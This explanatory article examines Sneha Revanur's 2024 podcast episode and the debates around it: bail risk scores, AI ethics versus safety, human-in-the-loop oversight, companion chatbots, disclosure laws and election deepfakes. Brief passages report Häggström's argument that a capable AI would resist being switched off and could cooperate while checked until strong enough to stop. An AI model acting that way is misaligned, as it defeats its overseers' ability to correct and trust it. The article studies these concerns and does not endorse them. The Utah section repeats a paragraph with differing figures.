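# Sneha Revanur on the Future of Life Institute Podcast (2024)

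## The episode, its guest and the group Encode Justice

*Sneha Revanur on the Social Effects of AI* (2024) is an episode of the Future of Life Institute Podcast, released on 16 February 2024. The Future of Life Institute is a nonprofit that tries to reduce catastrophic risks from powerful technologies, including AI, by making grants, educating the public and lobbying governments. Gus Docker interviews Revanur. The institute's staff page *Gus Docker* lists him as the podcast's host and director. Revanur is an American student activist who founded Encode Justice, a youth group that campaigns for rules on AI, in July 2020 at age 15. The group is now called Encode.

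The conversation lasts 57 minutes and 48 seconds and has eight chapters:

| Starts at | Chapter | Length |
|---|---|---|
| 00:00 | Encode Justice | 6:11 |
| 06:11 | AI ethics and AI safety | 9:38 |
| 15:49 | Humans in the loop | 8:10 |
| 23:59 | AI in social media | 6:43 |
| 30:42 | Deteriorating social skills? | 5:18 |
| 36:00 | AIs identifying as AIs | 7:36 |
| 43:36 | AI influence in elections | 6:56 |
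| 50:32 | AIs interacting with human systems | 7:16 |

The episode's longest chapter is about two camps, AI ethics and AI safety. People in AI ethics work on harms from AI already in use, such as bias and surveillance, while people in AI safety work on preventing severe harm from highly capable AI, including loss of human control. The episode's description calls the divide "illusory". A human in the loop is a person who must approve, or can override, what an automated system decides.

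The Future of Life Institute released the recording with this outline and a one-sentence description, but no transcript. The account of the episode is therefore based on the outline and description, and Revanur's arguments come from her dated statements elsewhere.

### Proposition 25 and the scoring of defendants

Encode Justice began as a campaign about bail. In much of the United States, a judge can require an accused person to put up money to go home before trial. Someone who cannot raise it stays in jail or pays a bail bond company a nonrefundable fee, commonly a tenth of the sum. A 2018 California law, Senate Bill 10, would have ended this system, but the bail bond industry gathered enough signatures to force a referendum before it took effect. The referendum was on the November 2020 ballot as Proposition 25. The Hindu explained in a 2023 profile of Revanur that a yes vote would have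 replaced cash bail with pretrial risk assessment, a statistical score of how likely an accused person is to miss court or be arrested again. Broadly, people with low scores would have gone home, people with high scores would have waited in jail for a hearing, and local court rules would have determined what happened to those in between.

The makers of such a tool use records of past defendants to find facts associated with missed court dates or new arrests, and they give each fact a number of points. In an invented example, a tool gives two points for being under 23, one for a pending charge, one for an earlier conviction and two for a missed court date in the last two years. A 21-year-old with a pending charge and one missed date gets 2 + 1 + 2 = 5 points. A 45-year-old with the same record gets 3. If "high risk" starts at five points, the 21-year-old waits in jail, while the 45-year-old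 may be released. If 35 of every 100 past defendants with five points missed court or were arrested again, the tool gives everyone with five points a 35% risk. It cannot identify the 65 in every 100 who would appear in court and avoid a new arrest.

In *How Youth Activism is Shaking Up AI with Sneha Revanur*, an interview on the podcast The Good Robot from her last years of high school, Revanur called age the single most powerful variable in these tools and said that its use harms young men of colour the most.

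Her larger objection came from reading about COMPAS, a commercial risk tool. In 2016 the investigative newsroom ProPublica compared the COMPAS scores of defendants in one Florida county with whether they reoffended over the next two years. About 45% of Black defendants who did not reoffend had received a medium or high score, compared with about 23% of white defendants who did not reoffend. Revanur told The Good Robot that this twofold difference had woken her up to bias in AI. Critics attributed it to the tools' use of arrests and convictions, which depend on where police patrol as well as on what people do, so two people who behave alike can end up with different records and different scores.

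The company behind COMPAS replied that defendants with the same score were arrested again at about the same rate, whatever their race. Both sides can be right. In a hypothetical example with two groups of 100 people, 50 people in group A get a high score and 30 of them are arrested again, as are 10 of the other 50. In group B, 20 people get a high score and 12 of them are arrested again, as are 16 of the other 80. In both groups, 60% of people with a high score and 20% of people with a low score are arrested again, so the tool looks even-handed. But among people who are not arrested again, a third of those in group A (20 of 60) had a high score, compared with a ninth of those in group B (8 of 72). The gap appears because group A has more recorded arrests overall. The dispute is therefore partly about why the arrest figures differ, and partly about which kind of fairness matters more when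 an error means a stay in jail.

Defenders of Proposition 25 replied that the scores would replace cash bail, which jails people for being poor. Bail lets a dangerous defendant go home if he has money and keeps a harmless one in jail if he doesn't, while even a biased score is at least meant to measure something relevant. This is a strong argument, and answering it requires showing that the scores would do worse than bail, not just that COMPAS is biased. The law also didn't specify COMPAS, but let courts choose from an approved list of tools. Some opponents also wanted to end cash bail, but feared that scoring would be hard to remove once the state had built its courts around it.

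Voters rejected the measure by roughly 56% to 44%, and cash bail stayed. On its website, Encode Justice says it "helped defeat" Proposition 25 in coalition with other California groups. How much it helped is doubtful, because the margin was about two million votes and the bail bond industry had paid for much of the campaign against the measure. Revanur recalled on The Good Robot that the measure had met "no organised pushback" before her group formed. That cannot be quite right, though she may well be right that hardly any young people had taken part. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *'An uprising'* (June 2021), however, she joined the campaign first and founded the group afterwards.

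The students came away from the episode with a general worry about AI. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice and runs a podcast, Revanur said she had pictured society handing more and more authority to AI, with criminal justice as the motivating example. At the time, she feared that the systems would not be good enough to justify the trust people placed in them, and she began to fear very capable AI only later.

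### The group at the time of the episode

After the vote, the group took on facial recognition, then surveillance, disinformation and other issues. By May 2023 it had added social media and job loss, according to *Sneha Revanur '26, founder of Encode Justice, advocates for youth voice*, a profile in her college newspaper, The Williams Record.

Counts of Encode Justice's members vary. *Encode Justice* on InfluenceWatch, a conservative site that tracks advocacy groups, lists over 600 students as of October 2023. The *Interview with Sneha Revanur, "the Greta Thunberg of AI"* (2024), which the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists ran a month before the podcast, gives 900 in 30 countries. The group's website later rounded this up to 1,000, with more than 50 self-run chapters. The Hindu reported that every member was in high school or college, and the work was unpaid.

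The volunteers ran phone banks, wrote open letters, lobbied legislators and taught workshops on AI ethics. The Good Robot interview says over 3,000 students had taken the workshops; by 2024 Encode Justice reported more than 20,000. The group also listed local limits on surveillance in Minneapolis, New Orleans and Seattle, advocacy on more than ten federal bills, and a part in shaping the White House's framework for an AI bill of rights and President Biden's executive order on AI. These are the group's own claims, and "contributed to" can mean anything from drafting a clause to signing a letter. The workshop figures are the easiest to accept, but they don't measure the group's influence on policy.

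Revanur was much better known than her organisation. She grew up in San Jose, in Silicon Valley, the daughter of two software engineers, and was in her second year of college when the episode came out. Politico had called her "the Greta Thunberg of AI" in May 2023. That July, Vice President Kamala Harris invited her to a White House roundtable on AI, and in September TIME put her on its first list of the 100 most influential people in the field. According to her official biography, Encode's *Sneha Revanur*, she was the youngest person at the roundtable, on the TIME list and at the World Economic Forum in Davos in 2024.

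Omidyar Network, the philanthropic organisation of eBay's founder, was Encode Justice's main early funder, according to InfluenceWatch. The Hindu also lists private donors, the Princeton Prize in Race Relations, America's Promise Alliance and the We Are Family Foundation. *Young Leaders in Technology Granted $2 Million to Create Safe and Inclusive Online Spaces* lists Encode Justice among 26 groups that shared $2 million from the Responsible Technology Youth Power Fund, an average of about $77,000 each. The fund had advertised one-year grants of $25,000 to $200,000 in Omidyar Network's *First of Its Kind Fund to Power Youth Leadership in Responsible Technology*.

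The Future of Life Institute has also funded the group. Its *Encode* (2025) records a grant of $250,000 for general support, which is more than the youth fund's maximum. The institute lists the grant among its *2024 Grants* without giving a month, so the award may have come before or after the interview. The two organisations were already allies by October 2023, when they sent congressional leaders a joint open letter, *AI Licensing for a Better Future* (2023), asking for three policies to address both current and future harms. The episode is therefore a conversation between partners. That doesn't make Revanur's claims less likely to be true, but they need testing against the views of people who disagree with her.

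### The case for youth advocacy, and Revanur's later doubts

Encode Justice's main argument for giving young people a special say about AI was that they will live longest with whatever governments and companies build, which gives them "a unique stake in AI's immediate and long-run impacts". Revanur gave The Good Robot further reasons. Her generation grew up with digital technology, so it knows from experience what a recommendation algorithm can do to a teenager's self-esteem. It had already mobilised against climate change and gun violence. And debates on AI ethics mostly took place among people with advanced degrees and did not include the people whom the algorithms judged.

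The argument from stakes is a good reason to hear young people, many of whom cannot vote. It doesn't show that they are right about bail or anything else, or that any particular group of them speaks for the rest. A thousand volunteers who chose to join an AI campaign are a tiny and unusual sample of their generation. The claim about experience is weaker. Revanur argued that people her age are less likely to see technology as neutral because they have felt its effects, but she offered no survey to support this, and growing up with a technology can just as easily lead people to take it for granted.

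By 2026 Revanur had serious doubts of her own about the old grassroots approach, mostly practical ones. Zershaaneh Qureshi, who interviewed her for 80,000 Hours in late May of that year, suggested that the approach might suit a moment when the public was so angry about AI. Revanur disagreed. She said the network could get many people to call their member of Congress, but it was "really hard to translate that into genuine political outcomes" with unpaid high school and college students, and the results did not justify the effort. This is hard to reconcile with the list of achievements on the group's old website. Her later judgement deserves more weight, since she had every reason to remember those years fondly and had by then seen the alternative approach succeed.

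She also declined to claim that she represented anyone. She said people's views on AI are too varied, and often too unformed, for her to announce "I am the voice of the people", and she did not want to overstate support that might not exist. The same reasoning counts against any claim to speak for a whole generation.

Encode now has professional staff, including a general counsel, Nathan Calvin, and a co-executive director, Sunny Gandhi, who speaks for it on state legislation. In California it has cosponsored bills, starting with the AI safety bill SB 1047. A cosponsor is an outside organisation that formally backs a bill and helps negotiate its text. Encode once recruited students, but it now brings together groups that already have a cause: parents whose children died after using AI companions, family-first conservatives, and singers and actors who fear voice cloning. One of Revanur's colleagues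 runs monthly calls that reach hundreds of allies. Revanur thinks these people should tell their own stories in their own words. This partly answers the worry about false representation, although somebody still decides whom to invite and which stories reach legislators.

Qureshi also raised the concern that a coalition this broad might agree on very little, which Revanur called fair. She replied that Encode keeps firm internal limits on what it will support. For example, Calvin checks child-safety bills for threats to free speech before the group backs a partner's proposal. She also gave trust much of the credit, since allies who have worked together for a year will get on a call about a disputed line instead of walking away. But the success she was proudest of was defensive. The coalition held off federal preemption, a national law that would override the states' own AI laws. She said herself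 that it is much easier to rally people with different goals against a common enemy than to get them to support the same thing.

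## Whether present harms and catastrophic risks are one problem

Encode's allies in 2026 want many different things. The split discussed in the episode is older and divides people who study AI's dangers for a living. In a 2022 talk, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had recently joined OpenAI to work on AI safety, joked that the AI ethics and AI safety communities "despise each other". The mathematician Olle Häggström quotes the joke in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024) and finds more truth in it than he would like.

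### Which danger should come first

Some critics want present harms to come first. AI already reproduces racial bias and helps people make fake pornography of strangers. These critics argue that talk of extinction distracts from such harms and benefits the companies. Alex Hanna and Emily Bender complained in Scientific American in 2023 that too much AI research comes from corporate labs, is shielded by trade secrecy and measures the wrong things. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute told The Verge, in *The Senate's hearing on AI regulation was dangerously friendly*, that industry figures use future harms to "position accountability right out into the future". Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, report the charge that elites worry about extinction because it is the one harm from AI likely to reach them.

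Other people put catastrophic risk first, meaning the risk that misuse of AI or loss of control over it causes mass casualties or worse. Geoffrey Hinton, who helped develop the methods behind modern AI, has called the replacement of humans by smarter machines "a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination", though he added that bias also needs urgent action. The case rests on scale and irreversibility. A 1% chance of killing all eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths. Extinction would also be permanent, whereas a county that jails people because of a biased score can drop the score, release them and compensate them. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to a *Nature* editorial against talk of an "AI doomsday", argues that such extreme stakes lower the bar for taking a risk seriously.

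The calculation depends on the 1% estimate, though, and much of the disagreement is about that number. Häggström gives three reasons for not setting it near zero. First, evolution produced human intelligence by crude trial and error, so engineers can probably build something much better. Second, they may do so soon. Third, a very intelligent system could pursue almost any goal, and almost any goal would give it a reason to gather resources and stop people from switching it off. AI has advanced so fast since he wrote in June 2024 that his point about timing needs little defence now. The point about goals is harder to settle, because it concerns systems more capable than any people have been able to study.

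Revanur rejects the choice between addressing present harms and addressing catastrophic risks. The joint letter from Encode Justice and the Future of Life Institute calls it a "false choice" and says that AI governance is "not zero-sum". Four days after the episode came out, she explained her thinking to the newsletter The Ink in the interview *Meet the college student trying to protect you from an "A.I. Chernobyl"* (2024). She said that many of AI's problems come from its "amplifying the worst of human nature" and of human institutions. For example, people who already spread political lies now have a better tool for it. But she also listed dangers that used to be beyond human ability, citing early reports suggesting that AI could give instructions for making biological weapons and that drug-discovery software could propose tens of thousands of lethal chemical agents. She allowed that even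 these might be amplification, but with far larger effects.

Amplification explains misuse well, since a police force that stops too many Black drivers and a terrorist who wants a virus can both do more damage with AI's help. It doesn't explain loss of control, where an AI does something that no human wanted. The joint letter warns of this danger too, but amplification can't connect it to biased bail scores.

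### The 22 goals of AI 2030

Three months later Encode Justice turned the argument into a programme. Revanur, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *AI 2030*, set 22 goals for governments and companies to meet by 2030. They arranged the goals in five groups, from trust to global cooperation. Sorting them by the kind of harm they address gives this count:

| Kind of harm | Goals | Examples |
|---|---|---|
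| Harm from AI already in use | 14 | Labels on AI content, limits on deepfakes, impact assessments, a right to redress, less environmental damage |
| Job loss and economic upheaval | 3 | Research money for AI that assists workers, a global retraining fund, basic income if conditions demand it |
| War | 2 | A treaty against fully autonomous offensive weapons, AI for peacekeeping |
| Catastrophic risk | 3 | A global authority, a global safety institute, national rules for the most advanced models |

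A few goals could go in another row, since the platform warns that AI weapons could themselves cause mass casualties. The count also doesn't measure importance. Revanur told Katyanna Quach, for *What Gen Z wants from AI policymakers* (2024), that the global authority was one of the platform's central proposals, and that it would take years and meet resistance abroad. Still, the platform mostly treats the two kinds of harm separately. The clearest exception is the safety institute, a counterpart to the physics laboratory CERN, which would make models "more equitable, controllable, and understandable".

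The signatures are better evidence for her view. The signers include Margaret Mitchell, chief AI ethics scientist at Hugging Face, as well as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known scientists to warn of catastrophe. People who disagree about which danger is greater can evidently sign the same list, at least when it doesn't rank the dangers. In the South China Morning Post article *Student AI activists at Encode Justice release 22 goals for 2030*, Luke Drago, who helped write the platform, said that catastrophic risk was also a promising subject for cooperation between the United States and China.

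### Keeping a human in the loop

In 2026, Revanur described to 80,000 Hours a society that hands more and more authority to AI. This idea links present harms to catastrophic risks better than amplification does. Each handover saves somebody time or money, but together they could leave people with little say over what happens to them. This connects bail scores directly to loss of control and suggests a remedy for both, keeping a human in the loop, which the episode's description stresses.

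Courts are a good place to test the remedy, because judges have used risk scores for years and researchers can check what released defendants did next. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) ran a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. In each of 1,891 cases, the Public Safety Assessment scored the defendant on age and criminal history, and a formula turned the scores into a recommendation of cash bail or release without payment. The judge saw the recommendation in about half the cases. The judge's decision differed from the recommendation 30% of the time when the judge had not seen it and 24.5% of the time when the judge had, so the advice had some influence.

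With the tool, the judge's error rate stayed about the same, where an error means requiring bail from someone who would have caused no trouble or releasing someone who then did. Following the tool automatically would have been worse, because it recommended unnecessary bail more often than the judge imposed it, especially for non-white defendants. These are interim results from one county, but they support keeping a judge involved in the decisions.

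*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) gives a much less flattering picture of judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. Between October 2016 and March 2020, judges there overrode the algorithm for 12% of the defendants it would have released and 54% of those it would have detained, according to a National Bureau of Economic Research summary, *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024).

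The economists then compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 70 of 100 defendants, they asked what would have happened if the court had instead released the 70 with the lowest scores. Nobody can observe how a jailed defendant would have behaved outside, but the court assigned cases almost at random, so the economists could estimate this from similar defendants released by more lenient judges.

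On average, the judges' overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, a 15% increase. Nine in ten judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% would have done better by flipping a coin. In a survey, the tenth who beat the algorithm said they gave weight to things it didn't consider, such as addiction, mental health and whether a defendant could afford bail. The weaker judges put too much weight on an out-of-state address. They also jailed more low-risk people after an unrelated case in which someone on release was arrested for a serious violent crime.

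The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The Wisconsin researchers counted the tool's harshness as error, whereas the economists removed it from the comparison by holding the release rate fixed. An algorithm can rank defendants by risk better than most judges and still set the wrong threshold for detention. The tools and the courts also differed, so this is probably only part of the explanation.

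Neither study found that judges simply followed the algorithm. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed the wider research and found frequent overrides, at most modest effects on decisions and no sign of over-reliance. This counts against Revanur's 2020 fear that people would "systematically defer" to unreliable systems. However, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges seeking re-election became much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Afterwards they returned to their usual behavior, with little change in misconduct. Judges who are free to disagree with a score may still follow it when a mistake could lose them an election.

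### Utah's disappearing doctor

A pilot in Utah shows how a program can be designed to phase out human review of each AI decision. Doctronic's AI renews prescriptions for 192 drugs for chronic conditions, including diabetes and depression. According to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, doctors check renewals in real time for the first 250 patients and after the fact for the next 1,000. The law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* instead describes checks on the first 250 renewals in each drug class, followed by checks on a random sample of about 10%.

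If the AI makes a serious mistake with one patient in 20, the doctor will almost certainly see one during the first 100 approvals. If the rate is one in 1,000, the chance that the first 100 patients include no such mistake is 0.999^100, or about 90%, and after 500 patients it is still 61%. The stages can therefore weed out a bad system but provide little evidence about rare errors. That seems reasonable for acne creams, since most mistakes will be mild and a patient can stop the treatment.

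If the AI makes a serious mistake with one patient in 20, the doctors will almost certainly see one in the first 250 approvals. If it makes one with one patient in 1,000, the chance that the first 250 patients include no such mistake is about 78% (0.999 to the power of 250), and the chance that the first 1,250 include none is 29%. The stages can therefore catch a bad system but may miss rare errors. It also matters whether the count restarts for each class of drugs, because 250 patients in total might include very few who take a rarely used class. For routine renewals, this risk may still be acceptable, since a doctor originally chose the drug.

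Staged oversight of this kind depends on everyone surviving the early mistakes and learning from them. Revanur drew a related distinction in 2026, saying that a cyberattack might do just enough damage to wake people up, while a biological attack seemed to her "a lot less recoverable". Staged oversight also depends on the AI behaving the same way when nobody is checking. Häggström describes the fear that a system with hidden aims would cooperate until it was strong enough to stop cooperating. Such a system could pass its first 1,250 cases perfectly, so the method that suits routine renewals would give false reassurance about the systems that worry him most.

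### Does one worry crowd out the other?

If society has a fixed amount of attention for AI's dangers, paying more attention to extinction leaves less for bias. But warnings about extinction might increase the total, which could help people working on bias. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three survey experiments with 10,800 people. They recruited 3,000 Americans two weeks before the podcast episode, 3,000 more people in May 2024, half of them British, and another 4,800 Americans in June.

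Participants read five headlines with short introductions, all about existential risks, all about immediate harms or all about benefits. A control group read none. Everyone then rated statements about what AI might do. In the first study, they rated AI's capability to cause each outcome. In the second, they rated the outcome's likelihood and impact, and in the third, they rated all three.

Reading about extinction raised people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. Their belief that AI could cause immediate harm also rose, by 0.18 and 0.12 points, although the smaller rise could be chance after correcting for the many hypotheses tested. But in the second study, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which just misses significance after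 the correction. There was no such drop in the larger third study, where people in every group thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

This is good evidence against the simplest form of the complaint, that frightening people about extinction makes them care less about bias. But it only covers answers people gave just after reading five headlines, and critics of AI safety also complain about how foundations spend their money and senators spend their time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same reservation about agenda-setting and funding. Häggström cites a preliminary study by Grunewald in which AI ethics gained attention and resources during 2023, after warnings of extinction made headlines. ChatGPT's popularity might have produced that gain even without those warnings.

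People who fear catastrophe may depend on the work against present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and found that those about lost jobs, strained relationships and poor mental health raised concern more than those about extinction. This may help explain why bereaved parents and musicians are valuable allies for Encode.

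### Do the same measures serve both?

The joint letter proposed a federal licence to address both kinds of harm. Independent evaluators would examine an AI system for bias and manipulation as well as for loss of control and help with weapons of mass destruction. The developer would have to show that the system's benefits outweighed its risks before releasing it. An article in Lawfare similarly argues that screening models for present harms before release also gives regulators a better chance to spot the dangerous ones, and that legislators can amend an existing law faster than they can write a new one. West told The Verge that she expected a "superficial checkbox exercise" that would let companies point to their licence and escape liability. Her objection applies to both kinds of harm, since a weak inspection would miss both.

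A shared licence would still need very different tests. An evaluator looking for bias compares error rates across groups of people, while one looking for weapons risk needs to know biology and chemistry. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that COMPAS, the commercial tool that first alarmed Revanur, seems to work much like a simple formula that adds up weighted facts. Laws on frontier models usually apply only above a threshold of computing power, so they would not cover it. The joint letter avoided this gap by also covering high-risk uses of narrow AI, so one regulator would handle both kinds of harm, though largely under different rules.

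Measures against present harms and catastrophic risks may sometimes conflict. Revanur told 80,000 Hours that she worries about the executive branch gaining powerful AI before the other branches do. She suggests speeding up the use of AI in Congress and the courts to preserve the balance of power. But she began by campaigning against algorithms in courtrooms. Although a judge could use AI for legal research without letting it score defendants or make decisions, her proposal would still bring more AI into the institution where she first saw it do harm.

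### Too weak or too capable?

By 2026, Revanur told 80,000 Hours, her early fear of weak AI that people trust too much had given way to a fear that society underrates what AI can do. She had been sceptical about what AI would be able to do, and friends who tried to reason with her had done little to change her mind. Then OpenAI released ChatGPT during her first year of college, and using language models every day, rather than any particular argument, made her see how wrong and dismissive she had been. This change began before the podcast episode, so she had already moved from one side of the divide to the other when she claimed it was illusory.

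The role of a human in the loop differs between Revanur's old fear, that a tool is too weak, and her new one, that a system knows more than the person checking it. A well-informed person can catch a weak tool's errors, and better technology reduces the problem. With a more capable system, overrides can do harm, as they did with most of the judges whom Angelova and colleagues studied, and better technology makes checking harder. The case for keeping the human must then rest on something other than accuracy. A defendant may be entitled to an answer from a person who can explain the decision, and people may want to keep the power to stop a system even if they sometimes use it badly.

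Revanur could fairly reply that the fears are compatible. A court can trust a crude score too much while a government prepares too little for AI that helps design a virus. Both mistakes come from not knowing what a system can do, and careful testing before anyone relies on it would help with both. It is sensible to treat the two as one problem in this way, though the camps would still have plenty to disagree about.

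Bristow and colleagues also regard the two-camp picture as a caricature, but they find two real differences behind it. One is how likely people think it is that AI will escape human control. The other is values, since AI safety tends to focus on the greatest number of people, including future ones, while AI ethics gives priority to those who are already worst off. Goodwill alone won't settle either disagreement. Revanur and her friends disagreed about what AI would become, and she now thinks she was wrong. Someone who still expects AI to stay weak has good reason to put any additional money into fixing biased scores.

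## Chatbots, social media and elections

Four chapters of the episode deal with how social media and chatbots affect their users and politics. Unlike the scores courts give defendants, these are things people choose to use, often many times a day.

### How feeds rank posts

A recommender system, the software that orders the posts in a feed, predicts how likely a user is to like, share or reply to each one. It multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the results and puts the posts with the highest totals first. Suppose a like counts for 1 point and a reply for 10. A friend's holiday photo with a 20% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply scores 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3. An angry political post with a 5% chance of a like and a 4% chance of a reply scores 0.05 + 0.4 = 0.45. The angry post comes first, even though the user is four times as likely to like the photo.

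Many people blame this kind of ranking for making politics more hostile. Others reply that users already hold their political views, and that a different feed would change little. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment that gave randomly chosen Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 US election. These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more posts from untrustworthy sources, but their polarisation didn't measurably change. Critics pointed out that Meta, which owns both platforms, had adjusted its ranking during that election to suppress misinformation, so the ranked feed probably contained less of it than usual.

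Two later experiments on X did find effects. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used a browser extension to reorder people's feeds for ten days during the 2024 campaign. Moving hostile partisan posts down warmed people's feelings towards the other party by about two points on a 100-point scale. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues assigned almost 5,000 American users to a ranked or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. People who switched to the ranked feed moved towards conservative positions on several issues, but people who switched away didn't move back. A likely reason is that the ranked feed had led users to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following afterwards.

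This may also explain the result at Meta, where the researchers only switched the ranking off. But all three experiments were about adults' politics, so they don't test Revanur's complaint on The Good Robot that recommendation algorithms damage teenagers' self-esteem.

### Companion chatbots and loneliness

Companies also compete for people's time with companion chatbots, which they design for ongoing personal or emotional relationships with users. Luong, a developer of the companion app OpenCharacter, told The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) that the impetus was to "just maximise engagement". The app's average user spent about 30 minutes a day on it, and the top 1% spent three to four hours. After Babel, the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's newsletter, warns that teenagers may feel safer with a companion that flatters them and always answers at once than in real relationships, which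 take uncomfortable work. Revanur spoke of "addictive AI companions" to 80,000 Hours in 2026.

The best argument for chatbot companions is that some people have nobody else to talk to. Scientific American suggests that isolated teenagers could use them to practise conversation, and cites a Stanford study in which 3% of users of the companion app Replika said it had directly helped them avoid suicide, though this figure relies on users' own accounts. Psychiatric Times (2026) says companions can also help older people with medicines and appointments, as well as keep them company. But it also cites early evidence that people who replace human company with a chatbot may find it harder to return to human relationships.

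Nobody has a good count of how many teenagers have such a relationship. All Tech Is Human's *AI Companions* cites a Common Sense Media finding that 72% of teenagers have used an AI companion and 52% use one regularly. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report from the technology commission of Virginia's legislature, cites a Pew survey in which only 64% of American teenagers used chatbots of any kind. The surveys evidently define their terms differently, and the higher figure probably includes a lot of casual use. Pew found that 14% of adults use chatbots for companionship or emotional support.

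Randomised trials have found smaller effects than either side's stories suggest. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared people who talked to a companion chatbot for at least ten minutes a day over three weeks with people who played word games. It found no significant difference between the groups in loneliness, social health or relationships. The chatbot group reported a stronger desire to connect with others after one and two weeks, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a chatbot satisfies the need for company.

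OpenAI and MIT ran a larger, four-week trial that randomly assigned nearly 1,000 people to a chatbot that used text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. According to *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), loneliness fell slightly across the groups, but people also socialised slightly less and became more emotionally dependent on the chatbot. Every group used a chatbot, so the researchers couldn't rule out holidays or the season as the cause of the changes in loneliness and socialising.

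People who used the chatbot most in that trial were also lonelier and socialised less. Critics of chatbots often quote this finding, but the researchers didn't assign how long anyone talked. Lonely people may talk to chatbots more, chatbots may make people lonelier, or both.

Encode's allies worry most about minors, but the trials studied adults, and JCOTS calls the evidence on minors limited. The trials are also too small to detect rare disasters. If chatbots drove one user in 10,000 into a crisis, a trial of 1,000 people would probably include no such case. But about half of American adults now use chatbots, so the same rate would mean roughly 13,000 adults in crisis. JCOTS recommends legislating before the science is settled, partly because governments waited too long with social media. This seems right for crisis protocols and incident reports, which cost little and would produce some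 of the missing evidence. Encode staff members Adam Billen and Nathan Calvin gave the commission background for its report.

### AIs that identify themselves as AIs

The episode's description stresses "the importance of AIs identifying as AIs". AI disclosure rules require an AI system to tell people they are dealing with an AI. The simplest reason for them is consent, since someone who tells a stranger online about a divorce may not have agreed to tell a company's software. Disclosure also protects trust between people, because anyone who expects undisclosed AIs has reason to doubt the humans too. Supporters also hope that people who know they are talking to an AI will be harder to manipulate.

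Several such rules are already in force:

| Rule | In force since | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| California's bot law (SB 1001) | July 2019 | Nobody may use a bot online to deceive people about its artificial identity in order to sell something or influence a vote |
| New York's AI companion law | November 2025 | Companion operators must tell users that they are not talking to a human, with reminders every three hours |
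| California's companion chatbot law (SB 243) | January 2026 | Operators must give notice if a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human; known minors also get a reminder every three hours |
| Article 50 of the EU AI Act | August 2026 | Providers must ensure that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious |

The European rule is the broadest, because it covers customer service and sales as well as companionship. Article 50 also requires labels on deepfakes. SB 243 exempts customer service bots, many video game characters and some smart speakers. JCOTS reports that many advocacy groups withdrew their support after industry won changes like these. Other states copied the law anyway, and 16 had passed chatbot laws by the end of July 2026. Congress had passed none, although the House had approved a bill to require chatbots to disclose that they are not human.

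One objection is that most people who use a companion chatbot already know it is an AI. They opened an app that advertises AI friends, and they become attached anyway. A reminder every three hours would also miss OpenCharacter's average user, who spends less than three hours a day on the app.

Disclosure also does little to make people harder to persuade. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) reports an experiment in which more than 1,500 Americans read messages about public policies that were labeled as written by an AI, labeled as written by a human expert, or not labeled. The messages moved people's views by 9.74 percentage points on average. The labels made no significant difference, even though 94.6% of the people who saw a label believed it.

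Some earlier experiments found a penalty for AI labels. But *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, shows that several of them measured people's opinion of the message or its source. In one, people who learned that an AI had written some advice thought its author was less competent but were just as willing to use the advice. A label can even help the persuader. In experiments described in Stanford Graduate School of Business' *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?*, people were more open to the opposing side's arguments when they thought an AI had written them.

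Consent and trust remain good reasons for disclosure. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports an "AI penalty", meaning that Americans and Britons judge political outreach less favorably when it involves AI. If people mind hearing from a machine, they have a fair claim to know when that happens, whether or not knowing changes their vote.

### From a cloned voice to persuasive chatbots

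On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of people in the state got a phone call in which a voice like President Biden's told them to save their votes for November. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had paid a magician $150 to make the recording with voice-cloning software. Biden won the primary easily. Eight days before the podcast episode came out, the Federal Communications Commission declared that existing limits on robocalls apply to AI-generated voices, and it later fined Kramer $6 million. A New Hampshire jury acquitted him of criminal charges in 2025.

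Many people expected much more AI-generated election deception in 2024, and Revanur told The Ink that political liars now had a better tool. Billen said in a joint interview with her that year, published on Encode's website, that deepfakes and disinformation were the AI problem young people felt most directly. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, counted only 27 pieces of AI-generated content that went viral during that year's British, French and European Parliament elections, and found no evidence that they had changed a result. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), found no intent to deceive in half of the cases. They argued that people could have made the deceptive ones cheaply without AI, and that such fakes succeed mainly with people who already want to believe them.

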